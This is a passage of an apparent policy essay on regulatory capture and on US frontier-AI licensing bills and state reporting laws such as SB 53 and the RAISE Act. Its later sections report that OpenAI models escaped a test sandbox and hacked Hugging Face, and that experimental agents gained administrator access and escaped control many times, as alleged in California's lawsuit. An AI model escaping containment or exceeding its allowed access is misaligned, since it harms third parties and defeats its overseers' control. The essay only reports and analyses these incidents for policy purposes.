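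Lobbying is growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, while Google's and Microsoft's barely changed, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. We can't tell from these totals what the companies asked for. Some want more oversight, including Anthropic, which has drafted its own bill.

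Some senior officials have also moved to developers. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, now works there too, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. The group also tracks former Biden officials who have joined the industry. But prominent cases can mislead. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 people who had led AI work at federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

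### Remedies and their record

Dividing oversight among several bodies forces a company to win over more officials. Moss and Carpenter cite economic theory that supports this approach, but they also cite Nolan McCarty's warning that in a complicated field, agencies that split scarce expertise may each depend more on the industry. Divided oversight helps when a company must satisfy every regulator. China and the European Union, for example, grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Divided oversight does harm when a company can choose its regulator, as American banks could before the 2008 financial crisis. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a more lenient regulator in 2007, and two federal banking regulators overrode state mortgage laws.

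In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take companies to court. Groups would compete for this role, so another could replace any that the industry won over. Daniel Schwarcz's study, as summarised by Moss and Carpenter, found that consumer representatives work best when they share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. AI groups may struggle to meet those conditions, because many independent researchers rely on developers for money or computing power. The groups would also need access to secrets that developers have good reasons to protect.

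Federal cooling-off rules generally stop senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but usually let them take a job with a company the agency deals with. A long ban on such jobs would remove the temptation that the patent study found. It might also remove the incentive that made securities lawyers work harder, and discourage AI specialists from joining the government.

An agency with its own testers can check what companies tell it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public-health agencies with the bureau that regulates firearms dealers, and found that the more independent agencies had built their own scientific expertise. With only four agencies, it is unclear whether expertise or the unusual strength of the gun lobby explains the difference. Still, a regulator can do little about a danger it doesn't know exists, as the 737 MAX showed. CAISI's evaluators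 would give the United States a starting point for building an agency that can do its own testing.

Published reasons let outsiders and judges see whether the evidence supports a decision, but they don't guarantee that officials listen. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also attack the reasons in court, as they did with the asbestos ban. The requirement to publish reasons would better protect strict regulation if it also covered decisions not to act, since corrosive capture often leaves no rule to challenge.

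### Whether early creation makes capture more likely

An AI industry with less money and fewer former officials on its payroll has less influence over the first statute. But early on, few people outside the companies understand the technology, so the regulator has to learn from the companies. A government that wants the industry to grow may also regulate it leniently without any lobbying, as happened with nuclear power. And on Bernstein's theory, regulators become more prone to capture as they age, so creating one earlier could also bring capture earlier.

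Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors, and that lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies whose work AI threatens might use a central regulator to hold AI back. A regulator captured by these groups would be too strict rather than too lenient, and entrenchment would also preserve its mistakes.

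The kind of power a regulator has matters more than when it gets that power. The Interstate Commerce Commission could decide whether the market needed another trucking company, which is a power that existing companies want a regulator to have. A power to inspect and test AI models is harder for an industry to turn against competitors, although the industry may persuade officials not to use it. Safety rules can also favour large firms unintentionally. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug trials and the 2010 bank reforms, whose fixed costs large companies bear more easily.

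Creating a regulator early probably lowers the risk of capture if it has its own testers and a guaranteed right to examine models, because officials now depend on what developers choose to disclose. Entrenching a power to decide who may enter the market probably raises the risk. If Congress wants licensing anyway, it could forbid the regulator from considering whether a new model would hurt existing companies, and let rejected applicants challenge the decision in court.

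## Proposals to license frontier AI

Congress has heard proposals to license AI since May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI was much larger by then, which fits Callander's race, but a president hostile to AI regulation had also taken office, which may help explain the change.

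### Proposals of 2023 and 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led that subcommittee and published a framework for AI laws in September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body would therefore judge companies' procedures more than the safety of individual models.

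The framework never became law. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme and leave licensing for later. The text on congress.wiki calls for a plan that would recommend licensing requirements based on the test results. Congress would therefore have had to vote again to impose them, once the industry was larger.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, gave the fullest early argument for government control in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a released model is hard to keep from misuse, and that its capabilities can spread quickly to other people. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to inform officials, and some means of making companies comply. One means they discussed was requiring a licence to release a model or to develop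 one.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further, proposing a model bill to create a new agency. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the agency would have monitored AI hardware as well as models and held emergency powers for imminent threats.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Supporters often called their idea an "FDA for AI". In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who had traced the FDA's strength to its reputation, and Carson Ezell found that the comparison fits badly in four ways. A drug is a fixed substance, while developers and customers keep changing a model, so officials would struggle to define what they had approved. Nobody can list all the harms a frontier model might cause or say how likely they are. Those harms can spread to people who never used the model, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patient. Several companies may build, adapt and deploy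 one AI system, so it is less clear who should answer for it.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed keeping the FDA's burden of proof, but with checks at several stages of a model's life. The FDA approves a drug for a stated medical use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute put more weight on the FDA's power to obtain information. Companies need the agency's permission to sell, so it can make them produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

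Another difference is that an untested drug cannot leave the laboratory by itself, whereas AI models have recently broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A licence that applied only to public release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

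These differences count against copying drug approval, but not against every kind of licence. Even the immaturity of AI testing isn't decisive, because the FDA developed much of its testing system after Congress gave it power over new drugs. But without reliable tests, officials might not be able to tell useful models from dangerous ones, and a strict approval rule would keep both off the market.

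### How the government reviewed models in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government a model to review up to 30 days before release. That week, Gizmodo reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, had no funding for the plan unless Congress approved it.

Later that month, without any new law from Congress, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that the treatment of one Anthropic model, Fable 5, showed that officials could already take a model down first and argue about it later. He supports that power but thinks officials improvised when using it, which damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology.

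OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration cleared the model for general release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this government approval in practice and puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing OpenAI's agreement. Hashim and colleagues also write that a licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

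Although the United States still had no licensing law, OpenAI waited for permission, and the action against Anthropic gave it a reason to do so. The government therefore exercised something close to approval power over at least one model, through pressure rather than a legal ban. This does not show that every developer needed permission for every release.

This arrangement is also weak by the standards of the earlier cases. The White House has not published the review framework it drew up in August, so outsiders can't check its decisions against its criteria. No statute establishes the Super Intelligence Force or its December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, so a later president could drop the whole arrangement or use it to punish a disfavoured company.

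### The federal bills and Anthropic's draft

Congress moved towards stronger proposals during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little. After an OpenAI model carried out a hack in July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It too would have overridden state laws.

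Obernolte and Trahan introduced their draft as the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three current bills with formal support from both parties. Anthropic gave some congressional offices its own draft, which Politico published in October.

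| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Commerce could block a dangerous model | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Verifiers that Commerce licenses | Temporary emergency orders from Commerce | Overridden |
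| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce could block release or issue an emergency halt | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court | Overridden |

Only the MONITOR Act would license models. The July FRONTIER Act would instead license the organisations that check developers. If a regulator did nothing, a new model would stay off the market under MONITOR, as a new drug does, but could be sold under FRONTIER, as old chemicals were.

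Developers' duties under the July bill depend heavily on its definitions. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies grow. A "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

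The verifier would apply a broad test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control. If the danger is imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

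A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a fresh finding of imminent danger. To keep a model suspended for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order and then four findings in a row. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. These limits guard against a hasty or political ban. They would suit a fault that the developer could repair in weeks but would work poorly for a model that remained dangerous for years.

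The SAFE AI Act would give the government more control. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the law would not apply for 18 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 15 over those 18 months.

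FRONTIER's July version wouldn't be much quicker. The department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the assessments would become compulsory up to a year after it licensed the first verifier.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft bill made that power hard to use. The risk had to meet the usual threshold of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, be imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

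Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies several weaknesses in the draft bill. Evaluators would need no licence, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal judge, who would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm that blocking the model might do but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted, not the harm of leaving it in use. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any stricter rule would need a new act of Congress.

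Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, and with ways to handle escaped models and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino defended going to court, comparing a dangerous model to an urgent workplace or chemical hazard and warning that the government could abuse a power to halt models. He also said the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power, and promised to narrow the draft's override of state laws.

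The workplace comparison partly supports the critics. Mowshowitz points out that labour officials can obtain a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He also argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the order in court afterwards. That seems right when a model is escaping or an attack is in progress. If a risk has been studied for months, a judge could hear both sides before release without adding much danger.

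### How each design could lose force

A later Congress could repeal any of these laws by an ordinary statute, so their staying power depends on the other routes.

Budget cuts would do the most direct damage to the SAFE AI Act, because it relies on evaluators paid by the government. If their number stayed the same while developers trained more models, each model would get less attention, as happened with reactors in the 1960s. Verifiers hired by developers would keep working after a cut, but there might be nobody to check their work. Under the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would pay fees, but only enough to run a public register of those companies. MONITOR has licensing's usual advantage against cuts, because companies would want the office staffed.

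That advantage disappears if the company can proceed once a time limit for approval expires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation but let developers ignore it once the deadline passed. Such a rule would restrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. Congress adopted a similar rule for drugs in 1938, and thalidomide stayed off the US market partly because one official kept restarting the review period.

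All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, so a change of personnel there could weaken them. A lenient official could approve every MONITOR application, much as the Federal Communications Commission renewed almost every broadcasting licence. Under July's FRONTIER text, the assessment duty starts only after the department has licensed a verifier able to take the work, so an official could prevent it from ever starting by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent this by barring very large developers from releasing new models if no verifier was available by a fixed date. Those developers would then press the department to license verifiers, though they might press for weak ones.

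The July bill has a stronger safeguard against the capture of verifiers. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has checked turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier that is lenient with one client could therefore lose its whole business. Anthropic's self-certified evaluators would face no comparable threat. But the rule works only if officials are willing to admit that a model in use is unsafe.

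The federal government can less easily leave a law unenforced when others can sue under it. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for many violations. However, a federal lawsuit would suspend a state's case over the same violation, and a binding settlement could end it. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle for little. The bill could reduce that risk by letting states continue their cases unless a judge found the federal settlement adequate.

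Courts could narrow any of the bills, but express powers to block models or set standards would help satisfy the major questions doctrine. Anthropic's draft carries the greatest risk of defeat in court because the government must win there before it can act. Licensing also raises a free speech problem. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A developer that was refused a licence could argue that a model's code and parameters deserve the same protection.

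The July bill could also exempt more developers over time. Officials must take better algorithms into account and aim the thresholds at developers that pose catastrophic risk. But they may only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms would often be a reason to lower them. A developer with no product to sell would also avoid the higher tiers however much it spent, because each tier requires revenue as well as spending.

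Preemption makes every other failure worse. If officials stopped enforcing a federal law that overrides state rules, states still couldn't act, though they could if Congress repealed it. The current bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a gradual decline in federal enforcement would do considerably less damage under them than under FRONTIER's July version or Anthropic's draft.

### The case against licensing

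Licensing, like drug trials, has fixed costs that large developers can bear more easily than newcomers. The July bill reduces this problem by reserving its most demanding duties for companies that have spent $10 billion, but it may miss a company that has spent less and copies a dangerous capability. Requiring a licence for every capable model would miss fewer such companies but protect incumbents more.

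Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to fit into any of these systems. In July Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting them. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while seeking limits that would remove what makes the models useful. Outside researchers can study an open model freely, and small companies can adapt one without a large developer's permission, so refusing a licence could seriously harm both groups.

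Checking a model before release is also most justified when the release is open, because an emergency order can make a developer switch off its own service but can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. Under the July FRONTIER text, releasing a model's parameters can be a reason for a new risk assessment. But an American licence would have little effect on a file published abroad. If foreign open models were nearly as capable, strict licensing would mostly handicap American developers of open models and reduce the danger only slightly.

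Reviews would need to be fast because a model can be out of date within months. In ten months, the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary drug, one developer can release several models, and a review that long would leave patients, scientists and people defending computer networks without the better model. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by testing during development. Frequent small updates would need a lighter process, perhaps with a full review only when tests showed a new dangerous ability. Some delay is unavoidable, because licensing requires the regulator to be able to hold up a release.

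Opponents also argue, as Altman did in 2025, that delay would help China. Since 2023, however, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although the assessment is largely about political content. A licence for public release would also let American companies keep training models and using them internally. They would lose revenue while they waited, but this would hurt them less than a halt to research. The objection is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which could slow the research itself while Chinese laboratories continued theirs.

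Events in 2026 have supported the objection about political misuse more than any other. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26. The dispute helps explain why Anthropic wants a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim thinks the company is now protecting itself from a capricious government at the expense of safety, but any developer that had angered a president would have the same fear.

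A licensing statute would give such a president more power over developers, especially if its test were as vague as the one for broadcasters. Limiting license refusals to named physical and security dangers, and requiring written reasons and a quick appeal, would make it harder to use that power against a model's political output. The government can already pressure developers without being bound by such limits, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would have protected developers from improvised orders, but an official could still have avoided it by giving a different reason or by asking a company to hold a model back "voluntarily".

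## Reporting duties as a first foothold, and the fight over state AI laws

A licensing office has to judge models that few people outside the companies understand. Some people therefore want governments to start with a smaller power, the right to know how frontier developers test their models and what has gone wrong. California and New York have taken this approach, while the White House and parts of the industry have tried to override state AI laws.

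### The case for starting with information

A reporting duty requires little of a company beyond paperwork, so legislators can often pass one when a stricter law would fail. The government then needs people to read the reports, and they learn the subject by reading them. The reports also provide evidence for or against stronger rules. Faster learning helped officials in the worked example of the race, and reporting could provide it without any increase in the use of AI.

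*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) outlined the "trust but verify" approach that California adopted. Under it, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the approach, presents it as an answer to a dilemma much like Collingridge's.

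The argument assumes that reports give officials accurate information and that officials tend to gain stronger powers afterward. Two older American schemes provide a rough test of both assumptions.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later Congress passed a law creating the Toxics Release Inventory. It required American factories with at least ten employees to report how much of some 300 chemicals they released each year, but didn't require them to release less. The EPA had to publish the figures.

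Many companies did so anyway. James Hamilton (1995) found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, the publicly traded companies in them lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than their competitors did. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% in a decade.

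Releases probably fell less than companies reported. A factory must report a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds and releases 5,000. If it cuts back to processing 24,000 pounds, it will release about 4,600 but report nothing, so a real cut of 400 pounds looks like a cut of 5,000. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in companies' reports also lacked the pattern that real measurements usually follow.

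Stronger powers did follow the inventory. In the twenty years before 1990, the EPA had set national limits for only seven toxic air pollutants. The inventory's first figures showed that factories were putting about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Nobody had been able to give Congress such a total before, and members cited it when they rewrote the Clean Air Act. The 1990 amendments listed 189 pollutants and ordered the EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them. The same bill also dealt with acid rain and city smog, and the first President Bush supported it, so the inventory was not the only reason it passed.

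The inventory also survived an attempt to weaken it. In 2006 the EPA let many factories give much less detail about smaller releases. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old rule in 2009. Journalists, local groups and state officials had been using the data for years, so they noticed the change and had a reason to fight it.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

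The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing anything. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for most accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent the Aviation Safety Reporting System more than two million reports.

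Because people choose whether to report, the system can reveal a hazard but can't measure how common it is. It also gave nobody new legal powers. NASA can issue warnings but can't order an airline to do anything, and the FAA already licensed pilots and aircraft. The system worked well alongside a strong regulator, so its success doesn't show that reporting leads to one.

Even a strong regulator can leave good data unused. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that, in a little over three years, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had access to these records but had not moved the helicopter route.

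### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

The first American reporting duty for frontier AI came from President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their protections against theft of the finished models, and their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

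The president could end the duty without a vote in Congress, just as his predecessor had created it. But the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up just after the order, kept many of its functions and became CAISI in June 2025. This only modestly supports the claim that reporting builds expertise, because the institute's evaluators learned mostly by testing models that companies voluntarily shared with them.

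### What California and New York require

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines in the same terms as the July FRONTIER Act. They also may not make misleading statements about whether they are following the plan, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The state sets no standard for the plan. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, so a company with a weak plan can comply by describing it accurately.

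Developers must also send confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes. These include reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using a model inside the company. California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both from public-records requests. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the office will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

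Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the plans and public reports the act requires are identical to California's. The two laws differ mainly in who administers them and how quickly companies must report.

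| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
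| Dedicated money | None | Charges on large developers |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's office can also write binding rules, whereas California gave no agency a general power to do so. Large developers will each pay a share of the office's costs, and the office must publish an annual report from 2028, according to the encyclopaedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office is therefore closer than anything in California to a permanent regulator with its own income and standing power. It has weaknesses also found in federal agencies, since very few companies will pay the charges and the governor appoints the head of the department. Davis Polk adds that the office may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, so a future head could adopt a lenient federal standard without any change in the law.

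California has started to acquire some expertise too. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

### What legislators gave up to pass them

Both laws are scaled-down versions of more ambitious bills. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual safety certificates and charge them fees, which it could have spent only with legislators' approval. Legislators later reduced the division to an advisory board. The version they passed would still have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to hire an outside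 auditor every year.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which is also aimed at the largest models, so that objection doesn't explain his decision. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a likelier reason, that legislators had softened the bill to overcome the industry's opposition.

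Amendments also weakened SB 53 itself. A version from the summer of 2025 required annual audits starting in 2030, a date chosen, according to the California Assembly's analysis, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that safety and liability provisions were removed after lobbying by technology companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection. It now mainly covers employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have less protection.

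The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. It would have let the attorney general read developers' safety plans, including the parts hidden from the public, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism is fair for a test as vague as "unreasonable risk", but her amendments removed the ban instead of making it more specific, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

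Reporting duties were easy to accept partly because legislators kept making them less burdensome. The legislative process also shows that entrenching regulatory authority was already hard by 2024, before most businesses depended on AI.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by the company's own published plan. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the plan required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It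 conceded to Nolan that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

This dispute shows both the use and the weakness of a law that enforces a company's own promises. Outsiders could compare the release with the plan only because the plan was public. But a company that writes its own rules can also interpret them and make the next version vaguer.

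A more serious failure followed in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it before OpenAI had linked it to its own testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, KQED explains, because an incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. The law also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe, but not when they do so during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

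In aviation terms, California required reports of crashes but not of near misses, which the pilots' system was built to collect. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely. It might therefore have covered the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could have argued about how much the attack raised the likelihood of such a harm.

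In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request a change to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover incidents that could bypass an outsider's security and expose confidential data. Under that wording, the law would still not require OpenAI to report a model that took over the company's own computers without touching anyone else's.

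California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that groups of OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has disclosed some incidents itself. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company had notified 100 outside organisations by September 30.

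The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. The case lends some support to Rinehart's argument that existing laws can deal with many AI harms. But the attorney general had to investigate for months to get part of the information that a better reporting rule would have delivered in 15 days. Disclosure did help the state's case in one way. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, and a company can be sued for that only if it has described them.

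On December 1, CBS News reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator were introducing a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). In under a year, California has moved from a disclosure law to a proposal for much stronger powers. This looks like the path from the toxics inventory to the 1990 amendments, except that the evidence came from the victim and from OpenAI's voluntary statements, with no visible contribution from SB 53's reports.

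### Attempts to override the states

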